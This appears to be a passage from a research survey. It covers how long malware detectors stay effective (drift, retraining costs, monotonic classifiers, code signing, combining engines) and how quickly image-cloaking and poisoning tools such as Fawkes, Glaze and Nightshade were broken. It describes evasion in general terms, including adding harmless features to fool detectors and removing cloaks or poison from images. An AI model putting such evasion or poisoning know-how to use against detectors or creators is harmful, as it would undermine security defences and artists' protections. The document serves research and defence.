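The rules in *TESSERACT* became standard practice, but they didn't make results comparable. *Breaking Out from the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025), co-written by several of the original researchers, tested five detectors on two collections of Android apps, APIGraph and Transcendent. Both collections follow the rules, and the researchers used apps from 2014 to 2018 in each. They trained each detector on one year, tested it on the next, and averaged the results over the four pairs of years. The average AUT ranged from 0.72 to 0.90 on APIGraph and from 0.56 to 0.71 on Transcendent. Every detector did worse on Transcendent, by 0.16 to 0.21.

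One reason is that APIGraph's harmless apps came from Google Play, while most of its malware came from VirusShare, a site for sharing malware samples. A detector can do well on such a collection by learning to recognise an app's source. Chow and colleagues trained five detectors on harmless apps from Google Play and malware from other app stores. The detectors scored between 0.81 and 0.94 when the test apps came from the same places. When the researchers swapped the sources, so that the malware came from Google Play, all five scored below 0.11.

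The dates were unreliable too. Both collections ordered apps roughly by when their developers built them. When Chow and colleagues reordered the apps in Transcendent by when they appeared in app stores, all five detectors declined more through 2017 and early 2018. Both versions of *TESSERACT* used build dates, so they probably understate how quickly DREBIN declined.

A detector's score can also depend on which years researchers happen to use. On the Transcendent dataset, the detector MalScan had an AUT of 0.42 when trained on data from 2015 and tested on data from 2016, but 0.83 when trained on 2017 and tested on 2018. A researcher with only one of these pairs could have judged MalScan useless or excellent, depending on the pair.

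Chow and colleagues then built a new collection that avoided these problems, with 159,839 apps published on Google Play between 2021 and 2023. The average one-year AUT was between 0.30 and 0.59. Ageing is unlikely to be the only reason for these low scores, because Google Play malware seems hard to recognise at any age. In a separate experiment with no time gap, DREBIN scored only 0.78 on Google Play apps, compared with its AUT of 0.53 on the new collection. The two experiments used different apps, so the difference between the scores is only a rough guide to the effect of time.

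### Drift and attack together

*Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) covers a longer period and tests whether an out-of-date detector is also easier to fool. It uses KronoDroid, a collection of Android apps from 2008 to 2020, about 78,000 run on real phones and 64,000 on simulated ones. The researchers trained seven kinds of classifier on one year at a time and tested them on other years. Some used static features, such as the permissions an app requests, and others used dynamic features, which count the app's calls to the operating system while it runs. The researchers also made small changes to the apps' features, designed to mislead a simple stand-in model, and checked whether these changes caused the seven classifiers to make more mistakes.

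With static features from real phones, the classifiers were right about 86% of the time on unaltered apps from other years and 60% of the time on altered ones. On simulated phones, the figures were 81% and 50%. The classifiers tended to lose more accuracy under attack as the gap between training and testing widened, with rank correlations between 0.56 and 0.76. But age mattered less than the alterations. On real phones, out-of-date classifiers were about 10 percentage points less accurate under attack than classifiers trained on the same year's apps, while the alterations lowered accuracy by about 27 points.

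With dynamic features, by contrast, accuracy on real phones was 78% without the alterations and 77% with them, so nearly all the loss came from drift. But the experiment allowed only very small changes to these features, so it doesn't prove that they are safe. The researchers also altered only lists of features and never built the corresponding apps, some of which might not have worked. Their figures therefore describe a weakness in the classifiers, and a real attacker might do better or worse. None of the seven classifiers was restricted to stop added content from making a program look safer.

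### What retraining restores, and what it costs

Retraining the detector on recent software is the obvious remedy for drift, but someone has to label that software first. Active learning reduces the work by having analysts label only the programs likely to improve the detector most, often those it classifies with the least confidence. Kan and colleagues retrained DREBIN and DeepDrebin every month for four years with different amounts of labelling. They cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 samples a day, which we can use to calculate the labour involved.

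| New apps labelled | Labels over four years | Days of work | DREBIN's AUT | DeepDrebin's AUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 1% | 1,993 | 25 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| 5% | 10,052 | 126 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 10% | 20,127 | 252 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| 25% | 50,355 | 629 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| All | 201,490 | 2,519 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

Labelling just 1% of the apps achieved nearly half the improvement that labelling all of them did. After that, each gain required much more labelling. Four years contain about 1,000 working days, so an average company could not have labelled all of even this fairly small collection. Labelling every app still did not quite bring the detectors back to the 0.85 and 0.84 they had scored with shuffled dates.

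The real volume is far larger. *CITADEL* (2025) reports nearly 300,000 new Android malware samples a month. At 80 a day, labelling 1% of one month's samples would take more than 37 days, so the company would fall behind even at the lowest labelling level in the table. Companies can use other firms' antivirus verdicts instead, but Pendlebury and colleagues cite evidence that these take about a year to stabilise. By then, DREBIN would already have needed replacing.

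Labelling was more effective in Minnei and colleagues' tests on Windows. With the best methods, labelling 10% of new files raised the average F1 from 0.66 to 0.90, compared with 0.91 when all of them were labelled. The choice of files mattered most when labels were scarce. With 1% labelled, the best method reached 0.78, while the worst scored 0.65, slightly below the original 0.66.

A detector can also set aside uncertain cases for a person to inspect. When Kan and colleagues tried this with DREBIN, it set aside 29,391 apps over four years, and its AUT on the rest was only 0.54, compared with 0.63 after retraining with 1,993 labels.

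It is less clear how much old data to keep when retraining. *SEED* warns that malware families often reappear, so a detector that forgets them will miss them when they return. But in *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift*, retraining on all earlier years raised accuracy on real phones only from 86% to 87% with static features, and lowered it from 78% to 69% with dynamic ones. The researchers suggest that old samples dilute what the classifier learns from new ones. That can't be the whole explanation, because training on only the latest three years also gave 69%.

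Minnei and colleagues found that retraining a detector on its own labels, which avoids paying analysts, was worse than not retraining it at all. On Windows, the average F1 fell from 0.66 to between 0.55 and 0.61, because the detector learned its own labelling errors and repeated them. Its labels helped only when analysts had also labelled 1% or 2% of the new files.

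## Which features made some malware defences last longer than others?

Scanners still search for fixed strings more than thirty years after the 1260 virus defeated the method, while DREBIN needed replacing within a year. Six features might explain why some defences lasted longer than others:

- The defence rests on an attacker's constraint.
- The defender can change it after attackers respond.
- Attackers can't test against it freely.
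- Each evasion costs the attacker more than each repair costs the defender.
- Users can tolerate its false alarms.
- It is one of several independent defences.

### Resting on an attacker's constraint

Malware authors can add code to a program more easily than they can remove it. Ransomware still works with unused calculator code attached, but it is useless if it can't read and write files. Attackers can exploit this against ordinary learned detectors. In a linear detector like DREBIN, features common in harmless software can have negative weights, so adding them lowers the score. Suppose a file's suspicious features add up to 5, and the detector raises an alarm above 3. Adding three harmless features with weights of −1 lowers the score to 2 without removing anything suspicious. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) cites an attack of this kind on PDFrate, a detector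 of malicious PDF files, which cut its scores from nearly 100% to a median of about 33%.

Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, proposed a detector that rules this out. A classifier $f$ is monotonic if raising a feature can never lower the score:

$$x_i \le x_i' \text{ for every } i \quad\Longrightarrow\quad f(x) \le f(x').$$

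In a linear detector, this means having no negative weights. Incer and colleagues used decision trees with an equivalent restriction.

The guarantee is only useful if attackers can't easily lower the features, so the researchers checked how easily an attacker could raise or lower each feature used by an earlier detector. They dropped features that were easy to change in both directions, such as the internet addresses a program contacts. They kept the library functions it imports and the files it opens, because an attacker can easily add more of these but may break the malware by removing any. A trusted company's digital signature is easy to strip from a program and hard to obtain, so they reversed that feature and counted a missing signature as suspicious. About 100,000 of the original 200,000 features remained.

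Incer and colleagues tested their monotonic classifier on 1.1 million Windows programs that VirusTotal had scanned between 2011 and 2014. At each of five dates, they trained it on earlier scans and tested it on the next 40,000. It detected 61.9% of malware on average, while an ordinary classifier detected 74.6%, both with false alarms on about 1% of harmless programs. They describe the difference of 13 percentage points as a trade-off for security. Even an attacker who knows everything about the monotonic classifier can't hide any of the malware in that 61.9% by adding content to it.

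Some of this loss of accuracy is unavoidable. If a harmless program has every feature that a piece of malware has, a monotonic classifier must score the harmless program at least as high, so it can't flag the malware without also flagging the harmless program. Herzog and colleagues found this problem with 32% of Android malware when detectors used the usual 10,000 features, but only 3% when they could use every feature in an app.

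They also compared ordinary and monotonic versions of several detectors on 224,965 Google Play apps from 2021 to 2024. One of the detectors was their own design, MalSets, which keeps only the strongest evidence of each kind instead of adding it all up. The table gives F1 scores with no attack.

| Detector | Ordinary | Monotonic | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalSets | 0.481 | 0.384 | 20% |
| DREBIN | 0.305 | 0.236 | 23% |
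| Boosted decision trees | 0.381 | 0.239 | 37% |
| DeepDrebin | 0.375 | 0.131 | 65% |

The researchers then simulated five attacks that added code from harmless apps. An attacker with full knowledge of the detector could hide at least 96% of the malware that each ordinary version had caught. None of the attacks hid any malware from the monotonic versions. How much accuracy a detector loses by being monotonic also depends on the data. In *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019), monotonic classifiers averaged 99% accuracy on a small PDF collection, with false alarms on under 2% of harmless files.

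*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) shows that any detector robust to a given set of changes can be rewritten as a monotonic one, if its features are suitably transformed. Every robust detector therefore depends on something those changes can't reduce.

But the monotonic constraint may be weaker than the defender thinks. Herzog and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can also remove or disguise suspicious features, and they did not test such attacks. A monotonic classifier offers no guarantee against a malware author who finds another way to do the same damage.

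### Approved-software lists and code signing

A scanner blocks a program only if something shows that it is malicious, whereas an approved-software list blocks every program that nobody has approved. Mutation doesn't help malware get past such a list, because the new variant isn't on it either. If the list also records a cryptographic fingerprint of each approved program, a virus that infects one of them changes its fingerprint, which reveals the infection.

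Scanning was nevertheless more common, and the computer scientist Diomidis Spinellis explains why. Comparing programs with known-good versions requires a system that started clean, and it can't help a user decide whether to trust software of unknown origin. Approved lists suit cash machines better than home computers, because most people install new software from time to time and a strict list would block it until somebody had checked it.

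Code signing divides the work of approving programs between certificate authorities and publishers. A publisher obtains a certificate from a recognised authority and uses it to sign programs, so a computer can check who published a program and whether anyone has altered it since. Deceiving the people who issue certificates is easier than forging a signature, which is extremely hard. Microsoft reports that malware families such as Kovter used trusted certificates, which the attackers had in many cases obtained by impersonating real businesses. The ransomware LockerGoga, which attackers used against industrial companies in 2019, also carried a trusted signature.

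Incer and colleagues had partly anticipated this problem. They trusted only publishers who, in their data, had signed at least 100 harmless programs and no malicious ones, and they checked the resulting list by hand. This would have excluded a fraudster with a new certificate, but a thief with an established publisher's signing key might still have qualified. Code signing rests on a real constraint, but attackers could get around it by fraud, so the first feature does not guarantee that a defence will last.

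### Changing the defence after attackers respond

Scanners that search for fixed strings have lasted because vendors kept adding new strings. Without updates, even a defence with a strong guarantee can become less effective. The monotonic classifier that Incer and colleagues trained in March 2013 detected 57% of malware at first and 44% in June 2014, while its false alarm rate rose from 1.0% to 4.6%. The ordinary classifier's detection rate fell from 68% to 47% over the same period. The monotonic classifier's guarantee covers additions to malware that it already detects, so it did not help against new malware with different features.

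Being able to update a defence isn't always enough to keep it working. Herzog and colleagues simulated attackers who disguised every malicious app while the defender retrained each month on 400 newly labelled apps, including some of the disguised ones. Over the 30 months of the test, the attackers could still hide all the malware that DREBIN would otherwise have caught, and its F1 score was zero. Retraining worked much better for DRMD, a newer detector, where the share hidden fell from 100% to 26%. The code added to disguise the apps had never fooled the monotonic detectors.

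### What attackers and defenders know about each other

Traditional antivirus software let attackers test their malware in private. They could install a copy, disconnect it from the internet and modify their malware until the scanner no longer flagged it. Microsoft describes this as the usual pattern, and adds that criminals could pay evasion services to make it easier. When the detector runs on the vendor's servers instead, attackers must either release their malware untested or test it where the vendor can watch.

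In *Arms Race in Adversarial Malware Detection*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) surveyed how knowledge helps attackers and defenders. Many attackers train a substitute detector, learn to evade it, and then try the same changes against the real one. Li and colleagues conclude that this approach depends heavily on knowing which features the defender uses, and they recommend keeping those features secret. How freely an attacker can change a file without breaking it also matters a great deal. Effective defences often require the defender to know what those changes are, which is hard to learn in practice.

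Secrecy helped in Herzog and colleagues' experiments, but even the least informed attackers usually succeeded. Attackers who knew nothing about the features and added code at random could hide on average 62% of the malware that ordinary detectors had caught. Those who knew the features but still chose at random could hide 83%, and those who knew the whole model could hide 96%. Each attacker could add up to 100 pieces of code, which is a generous limit.

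Limiting the number of tests can also fail. Li and colleagues mention a PDF detector whose designers restricted how often anyone could query it, then defeated the restriction themselves with a search that needed fewer queries. Such limits are not always necessary either, since the monotonic detectors withstood added code even when the attacker knew everything about them.

The rule about defenders has an exception too. Li and some colleagues won a 2019 malware classification contest, organised by a researcher at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, without knowing anything about the attack they would face.

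### Making evasion cost more than repair

In March 2013 the security specialist David Bianco ranked the clues that defenders look for by how hard they are for an attacker to change, and called the ranking *The Pyramid of Pain*. This table lists its six levels, starting with the easiest to change.

| What the defender looks for | What the attacker must do |
|---|---|
| File hashes (fingerprints calculated from a file's contents) | Change any part of the file |
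| Internet addresses | Move to another address or use a proxy |
| Domain names | Register and host a new name, then wait up to a day or two for it to work everywhere |
| Traces left on a network or computer | Reconfigure or rebuild the attack tools |
| The tools themselves | Find or write different tools |
| Tactics, techniques and procedures | Learn another way of working |

The ranking is a practitioner's judgement, and for most levels nobody has measured the delay. But it fits the history of polymorphic viruses, which antivirus companies handled much better once generic decryption made repairs easy.

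*Summiting the Pyramid* (Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke, 2024) describes a project at the Center for Threat-Informed Defense that turns Bianco's idea into a method for scoring detection rules. The highest scores go to rules that detect behaviour no version of a technique can avoid. For these rules, being very hard to evade is almost the same as relying on a constraint on the attacker.

Lists of known malicious files are the main counterexample. They are at the bottom of Bianco's ranking, and Sqrrl's *A Framework for Cyber Threat Hunting Part 1* warns that hashes change so easily that they may not be worth tracking. Yet most of the engines that Haq and colleagues studied still used such lists in 2023. A single entry is easy to evade, but a vendor can easily add another once somebody has identified the new file. Bianco's ranking is therefore a better guide to how long one entry lasts than to how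 long the whole method does.

### Keeping false alarms tolerable

Users have put up with signature scanning for so long partly because a string taken from a known virus rarely turns up in a harmless program. This holds only if the string is long enough, as vendors learned from Washburn's viruses. Spinellis notes that an 18-gigabyte disk full of music is likely to contain any given four-byte pattern. There are about 4.3 billion such patterns, so if the bytes were random, each would appear about four times on average.

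More ambitious detectors have often had trouble with false alarms. Li and colleagues found that one of the strongest PDF detectors and the strongest Android detectors still flagged too many harmless files. Detectors that look for behaviour attackers can't avoid also raise false alarms if honest administrators behave the same way. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Summiting the Pyramid v3.0.0* added a method for judging intent from context, partly to reduce false alarms in such cases.

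Even a 1% false alarm rate can be too high, since it would mean 20 false alarms on a computer with 2,000 harmless programs. A low rate also doesn't make a detector hard to evade. Incer and colleagues tested an ordinary classifier that wrongly flagged only 0.9% of harmless programs, but they considered it to have essentially no security against evasion. False alarms seem to have more effect on whether people keep using a defence than on whether attackers can beat it.

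### Using several independent defences

Haq and colleagues simulated the effect of using several antivirus engines at once. In each run, they picked 20 engines at random and added them one by one, counting a sample as detected if any engine flagged it. They did 100 runs with their collection of 635,000 malware samples, and 10,000 runs for each of four days of scans of the 1,500 newer samples.

Detection rose steeply with the first few engines and then levelled off. Haq and colleagues put the best number at five to seven for the large collection and three to five for the small one. They advise against using more than seven because the extra detections would not justify the cost, though their simulation left out licence fees. Waiting up to 60 days for updates helped much less than adding engines.

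The engines' mistakes were probably not independent. If three engines each detected 72% of samples, like the median engine in the study, and made independent mistakes, they would together detect

$$1-(1-0.72)^3 \approx 98\%$$

and a fourth would have little to add. That the gains continued to five engines or more suggests that many engines miss the same files. One likely reason is that some products share an underlying engine, as half of those in AV-Comparatives' 2026 test did.

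The simulation also used only malware, so it couldn't measure false alarms. If seven engines each flagged 1% of harmless files, independently of one another, together they would flag almost 7%. An organisation would have to accept that rate or act only when two engines agree, which would lose some of the extra detections.

Incer and colleagues combined their two classifiers by flagging a program if either one did, and adjusted both to keep the overall false alarm rate at about 1%. The combination detected 73% of malware, almost as much as the ordinary classifier alone. The monotonic classifier caught 56%, which attackers could not hide by adding content, and the ordinary classifier caught another 17%, which they could. Combining the two recovered most of the lost accuracy, but only against attackers who weren't trying to evade the ordinary classifier.

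Microsoft uses monotonic models in a similar way. It added the first to its Defender antivirus in late 2018 and soon had three running alongside its ordinary models. The monotonic models detect less malware overall, but on an average of 200,000 devices a month, one of them blocks malware that nothing else catches.

Using many detectors doesn't help if they all have the same weakness. In Herzog and colleagues' tests, an attacker with full knowledge could hide everything that a random forest (a classifier in which many decision trees vote) had detected, because all the trees used the same features and the same kind of harmless content caused them to make errors.

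### What theory rules out

None of these features can make a detector perfect. Cohen's proof, in its best-known form, starts from the assumption that a perfect virus detector exists. Somebody could then write a program that runs the detector on its own code, spreads if the answer is "harmless", and does nothing if the answer is "virus". Either answer would be wrong, so a perfect detector cannot exist.

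Spinellis considered the easier task of recognising the mutations of one known virus whose length has a fixed limit. He designed a virus that carries a logical formula with $N$ true-or-false variables. Each new generation tries the next combination of values and records whether any combination so far has made the formula true. A detector that could always tell whether a file with a recorded success was a descendant of the original virus would also determine whether the formula can ever be true. Determining that is NP-complete, meaning that a fast method for it would also solve a huge range of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Trying every combination soon becomes impractical as $N$ grows, since 50 variables have more than a quadrillion combinations.

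Both results concern detectors that never make a mistake, which users don't need, so neither determines how long a practical defence lasts. Spinellis points out that a scanner could flag every file with the general form of his virus, including a few that weren't its descendants. It would run quickly, and users would probably accept the occasional false alarm. His result also concerns the hardest cases, which malware writers don't necessarily produce.

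The same mathematical limits applied in 1989, when fixed strings caught almost every virus, and in 1991, when Tequila got past every scanner for some weeks, so something else must determine how long a defence lasts. Virus writers had become more skilled between those dates, and generic decryption later reduced the work of responding to them.

### How far to trust the list

Anybody who already knows which defences lasted can find features they have in common. A fairer test would rate defences before anyone knew how long they would last, then check the ratings years later. The malware record can't be used for such a test, and it contains few cases. Six features that are each either present or absent can occur in 64 combinations, but there are perhaps half a dozen well-documented methods to compare.

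The features also tend to occur together. Generic decryption relied on a constraint that attackers faced, which also made it easy to repair. Microsoft's monotonic models rely on a constraint too, but they also run alongside other models, on servers where the company can update them and watch for attackers' tests. If they last, we won't be able to tell from their history alone which of these advantages mattered most.

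Popularity also makes defences hard to compare, because popular ones attract more attacks. DREBIN and PDFrate each went through several rounds of attack and repair, partly because so many researchers had studied them. Li and colleagues list five papers proposing defences that had not yet gone through any such rounds. Those defences might be excellent, or nobody may have bothered to attack them. But popularity can also lengthen a defence's life, because a popular product earns money that its maker can spend on repairs.

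Experiments that change one thing at a time are better evidence than these histories. They most strongly support basing a defence on a constraint the attacker faces. Herzog and colleagues tested ordinary and monotonic detectors with the same apps and attacks, and successful evasion fell from nearly 100% against the ordinary detectors to zero against the monotonic ones. Tests of the same detector with and without retraining also give good support for updating. Limiting what attackers know and combining several engines both helped in experiments, but less than their advocates might hope. The evidence on how much effort evasion takes compared with repair comes mostly from practitioners' estimates. All the experiments measured how much malware a detector caught, so they are a better guide to which features matter than to how many years each one adds.

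## How long has data cloaking protected faces and artwork?

Researchers have broken each of the best-known cloaking tools within two years of its publication. Fawkes, the first to become popular, appeared in 2020, so cloaking has a longer record than most methods for protecting model weights.

### How a cloak works

A face-recognition system uses a trained network, called a feature extractor, to turn each photograph into a list of numbers. Two photographs of the same person should give similar lists. To name the person in a new photograph, the system looks for the stored photograph whose list is closest to the new one's.

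Some changes too small for people to notice can shift these numbers a long way. As *Oriole* (2021) describes it, Fawkes first chooses a target that is very different from the owner's picture. If $g$ is the extractor, $x$ the picture and $t$ an image of the target, the tool looks for a change $\delta$ that makes

$$\lVert g(x+\delta)-g(t)\rVert$$

as small as possible without becoming visible. The owner posts $x+\delta$, and a company that collects it attaches the owner's name to the wrong features. When a camera later photographs the owner, the features of the new picture are nowhere near the ones on file.

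The owner can't know which extractor the company will use, so the tool calculates the change using extractors that are already public. The owner hopes the change will fool others too.

Glaze applies the same idea to artistic style. Somebody can imitate a painter by fine-tuning an image generator on a few of the painter's works. *Glaze* (2023) reports that if those works are cloaked, the generator's pictures come out in a recognisably different style. The model might process a cloaked realistic charcoal portrait as if it were a Jackson Pollock.

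Nightshade is meant to damage the model itself. Hackaday's *Creators Can Fight Back Against AI With Nightshade* (2024) repeats an example in which a model trained on enough altered pictures of cows produces a handbag when asked for a cow. "Unlearnable" datasets are meant only to keep a model from learning much that is useful from the data.

### Fawkes and LowKey

The SAND Lab at the University of Chicago released its cloaking tool, Fawkes, in summer 2020. *Fawkes* (2020) claimed at least 95% protection, and the developers reported complete success against the face-recognition services of Microsoft, Amazon and Face++. Another group released LowKey, a similar tool that runs on a website, in January 2021.

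In June 2021, Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues tested both cloaks on photographs of 530 celebrities in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*. For each of 20 people, they cloaked every picture of that person that the system would learn from, then showed it uncloaked photographs of the same person. With an older extractor called WebFace, the system gave the wrong name 55% to 77% of the time, depending on the cloak, compared with 8% for people whose pictures weren't cloaked.

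The original Fawkes had a substantial effect only on WebFace, the extractor its developers had designed it against, and it failed against several extractors that were older than Fawkes. These results are hard to reconcile with the developers' claims, though the different set-ups may explain part of the gap. The developers had assumed a company that trains a classifier on a fixed list of people, while Radiya-Dixit and colleagues mainly tested a system that looks for the closest match.

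Fawkes 1.0, a major update from April 2021, did much better. It caused errors every time against the extractor it targeted and also worked on other established ones. But it failed against MagFace, which had come out a month before the update. LowKey fooled MagFace and failed only against an extractor that the researchers had built from CLIP, a general image model that OpenAI released in the same month as LowKey. The researchers knew of no face-recognition system built on CLIP, so LowKey probably still worked against many systems then in use.

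Anyone could run Fawkes and LowKey, so a company could counter them without waiting for a better extractor. By training a model on the tools' output, it could recognise cloaked users as reliably as uncloaked ones. The researchers could also detect cloaked pictures with 99.8% precision and recall.

According to BGR's *This Free App Protects Your Photos From Facial Recognition* (2026), the Fawkes developers reported signs in early 2021 that Microsoft's Azure service had become resistant to Fawkes through training, and they promptly patched the tool. Microsoft may not have intended this. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues point out that many users have both cloaked and uncloaked pictures online, and a model trained on both may learn to ignore the cloak.

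At the launch, the lab's co-leader Ben Zhao told the University of Chicago's computer science department that he expected short-term countermeasures but a lasting role for such tools. The lab last updated Fawkes in May 2022, after about 840,000 downloads. Micah Goldblum, who helped develop LowKey, was less confident, telling Scientific American that future models could make cloaks obsolete.

### Why a trainer can store pictures and wait

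Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argue that no update could have saved these tools. Suppose a user posts a photograph cloaked with the best tool available, and a company downloads a copy. The user can later delete the original or replace it with a better-protected version, but can't alter the company's copy.

The company can keep that copy and still use it years later, because a model trained on pictures of somebody at 20 can reliably recognise the same person at 30. Sooner or later somebody publishes a better extractor, perhaps without knowing about cloaking. The company runs it on the old pictures, and if the old cloak doesn't work against it, the user is no longer protected.

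The user may by then have switched to a newer cloak that works against the new extractor, but the company can ignore the newer pictures and rely on the old ones. A cloak therefore protects the user only if it works against every extractor that anybody develops while the face stays recognisable.

An invented figure shows how quickly this adds up. If there is a probability $p$ each year that a new extractor defeats a given cloak, the chance that the cloak still works after $n$ years is

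$$(1-p)^n.$$

With $p$ at 20%, only about 11% of cloaks would still work after ten years.

To test whether cloaks age like this, the researchers used ordinary image classifiers, because old and new versions are easy to obtain. They calculated changes that fooled leading models from around 2015, and these also fooled other models of that period but had almost no effect on later ones.

They also considered what might still protect users. A tool that added secret randomness for each person might stop a company from preparing a model against it, but designing one is an open problem, and the company could still wait for newer models. A company might also not want a resistant extractor if it were less accurate on ordinary pictures. But the researchers combined one with MagFace, using the resistant extractor only when MagFace was unsure, and lost no accuracy.

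The argument is weaker for a user who needs protection only for a short time, since a cloak that fails in 2030 may still have defeated a stalker in 2026. The argument also assumes that the company has uncloaked pictures of the user, which is usually true. Many people had such pictures online before Fawkes existed, and in the tests a single one was enough to reduce protection significantly.

### Glaze and the imitation of style

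According to Chicago magazine's *The Great AI Art Heist* (2025), the SAND Lab began work on Glaze after Kim Van Deun, a Belgian illustrator, emailed to ask whether Fawkes could protect her art. Fawkes couldn't, and the lab released Glaze in March 2023. In the developers' own evaluation, imitation succeeded 96% of the time with uncloaked art and 6% of the time with cloaked art.

The first claim to have beaten Glaze is weak evidence. Spawning's *We tested Glaze art cloaking* reports that the company beat it in less than an hour. But Spawning ran a rival scheme for opting out of AI training, and it judged the results by eye. It also chose Salvador Dalí, whose style image generators may already know, and its testers thought even the pictures generated from the glazed works looked like Dalí's.

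A more serious attack, IMPRESS, appeared at a research conference in late 2023. The Glaze team replied in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (Shan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) that the attack had little effect on the work of artists who weren't already famous. They also objected that its creators had relied on automated scores instead of human judges.

In June 2024, Hönig, Rando and colleagues answered both objections in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*. They imitated five historical and five contemporary artists, and tested the protection tools Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. People compared a picture from a model trained on protected art with one from a model trained on unprotected art, and chose the better one. They should choose the first model's picture about 50% of the time if protection had no effect, and close to 0% if it was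 very strong.

Glaze's own results implied a figure of at most 10%. Hönig and colleagues got 30% before trying to remove the cloak, apparently because their fine-tuning software differed slightly from the developers'. Their best single attack raised the median for Glaze to 40%. That attack worked about equally well for historical artists (42.2% across the three tools) and contemporary ones (43.5%), so fame did not explain the result. When the forger could try four attacks and keep the best picture each time, most artists had no measurable protection, though the baseline in that comparison got only one attempt.

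The judges were paid online workers, because most artists the researchers approached were reluctant to take part. An artist might notice flaws that these workers missed, but Hönig and colleagues argue that ordinary people are potential customers, so imitations that satisfy them could hurt an artist's business.

Protection also varied considerably between artists. It looked strongest for artists the model imitated badly even from unprotected work, so Glaze may have contributed little to some of its apparent successes.

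The Glaze team accepted that the attack had a significant effect on version 1 and some effect on 2.0. It replied that removing the cloak also destroys detail, especially in faces and textured art, although the researchers' own code produced better pictures than the team's first attempt to reproduce it. The team then released version 2.1 with added resistance. By November 2026, Glaze's home page, *Protecting Artists from Generative AI*, offered version 2.2, which the team announced as supporting new graphics cards. Version 2.1 was still the latest update described there as a response to an attack.

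### Nightshade and unlearnable data

Earlier attempts to corrupt a model usually needed to poison nearly 20% of its training data, which is impossible for a generator trained on billions of pictures. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Nightshade*, observed that such a model sees far fewer pictures of any one concept, and claimed that a small number of poisoned pictures could corrupt that concept. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that the damage can also spread to related concepts, so that poisoning "dog" can spoil "wolf" and "puppy".

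The Nightshade paper appeared in October 2023 and the tool in January 2024. Tech Monitor quotes Zhao calling the tool a "last defense for content creators against web scrapers". Nightshade harms a model only if enough poisoned pictures of the same thing reach it, so individual artists depend on one another.

*Light in the darkness* (Research in Germany, 2025) announced on 18 June 2025 that Nightshade had been broken, and *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) gave the details that August. The LightShed system detected 99.98% of Nightshade images, flagged no clean ones, and removed the poison. It also worked against Glaze. Like the trainers in the Fawkes experiments, it depended on the protection tools being publicly available.

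At that detection rate, about 200 out of a million poisoned pictures would get through, probably too few to matter if they showed many different things. Detection alone can still leave artists with what many Nightshade users want, because a company that throws out every Nightshade picture has stopped using their work. LightShed is more damaging because it lets the company clean the pictures and train on them. The Glaze site, which the same lab runs, lists IMPRESS and the 2024 attack as the two known attacks on Glaze and doesn't mention LightShed.

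Unlearnable datasets gave protection for a shorter time. Huang and colleagues introduced "unlearnable examples" in January 2021 to make personal data useless for training. By June, *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) had presented a stronger version, which cut a model's accuracy on protected faces to 8%, half the accuracy under the original method. Hönig and colleagues cite papers from the same year as evidence that these methods fail once a trainer adapts to them. The trainer already has the data and can choose a training method that the protection doesn't block.

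### How long the tools lasted

The table counts from the first paper or release to the first clear public break.

| Tool | Published | Broken | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fawkes | February 2020 | June 2021 | 16 months |
| LowKey | January 2021 | June 2021 | 5 months |
| Unlearnable examples | January 2021 | During 2021 | Under a year |
| Glaze | February 2023 | June 2024 | 16 months |
| Nightshade | October 2023 | June 2025 | 20 months |

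Some of these figures could be lower. Glaze would have lasted about ten months if IMPRESS counts as a break, and Fawkes about a year if the trouble with Azure counts as one. Fawkes 1.0 lasted two months, from April to June 2021.

The figures also reflect when researchers published attacks more than how strong the tools were. In Hönig and colleagues' study, the most successful attacks used only techniques older than the tools, so the researchers believe that even unskilled forgers could have beaten the tools from the first day. Nightshade may likewise have lasted 20 months only because nobody published a strong attack sooner.

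Attacks have since become easier. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...* (Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) found that general-purpose image generators could undo six protection schemes, ranging from watermarks to Mist. Without being adapted to any of the schemes, the generators did better than specialised attacks in all four comparisons, including one with LightShed on images protected by Mist. The paper reports the best of several variants in each case, so a single attempt might do worse.

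Larger and more advanced generators removed the protection more effectively, as expected from the argument about waiting. The companies that built them were trying to make better pictures, and the ability to remove cloaks was a by-product. Pleimling and colleagues also tried to redesign two of the schemes to withstand the attack, but neither attempt worked.

### Whether updates help pictures already online

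A new version of a cloaking tool can't change the copies that a trainer already has, and it may not protect the owner's later pictures either. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues cloaked half of each user's photographs with the original Fawkes and half with version 1.0. The extractor had failed every time when all the pictures carried the newer cloak, but with this mixture it made errors only 6% of the time.

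The Glaze team compares its work to antivirus software and spam filters, which are useful even though attackers eventually get past them. It says that artists will re-glaze their images as needed. But an antivirus update protects the customer's computer the next time an old virus arrives, whereas re-glazing a painting changes only the artist's copy. A forger may already have the earlier version or find it in an internet archive.

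Updates probably help new artists most, because they have no older work online. Established artists have less to gain, since Hönig and colleagues needed only 18 pictures to imitate an artist. Artists whose style changes might also benefit in a way that Fawkes users can't, because old paintings would teach a model only the old style.

### What cloaking can still do

Cloaking works best against a trainer who doesn't know about it or doesn't care. The 55% to 77% error rates with WebFace would be a nuisance to a company that scraped the web for faces and never checked for cloaks. Nightshade's supporters hope the risk of poisoned pictures will persuade companies to stop scraping. Glaze and Nightshade together had 8.8 million downloads by mid-2025, according to the LightShed paper, so a company collecting art in bulk could easily pick up pictures altered with them.

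These tests don't show how many trainers take no countermeasures, and even those who take none may get past a cloak by accident. MagFace's developers didn't need to know about Fawkes to defeat it, and Glaze lost much of its effect when Hönig and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning software.

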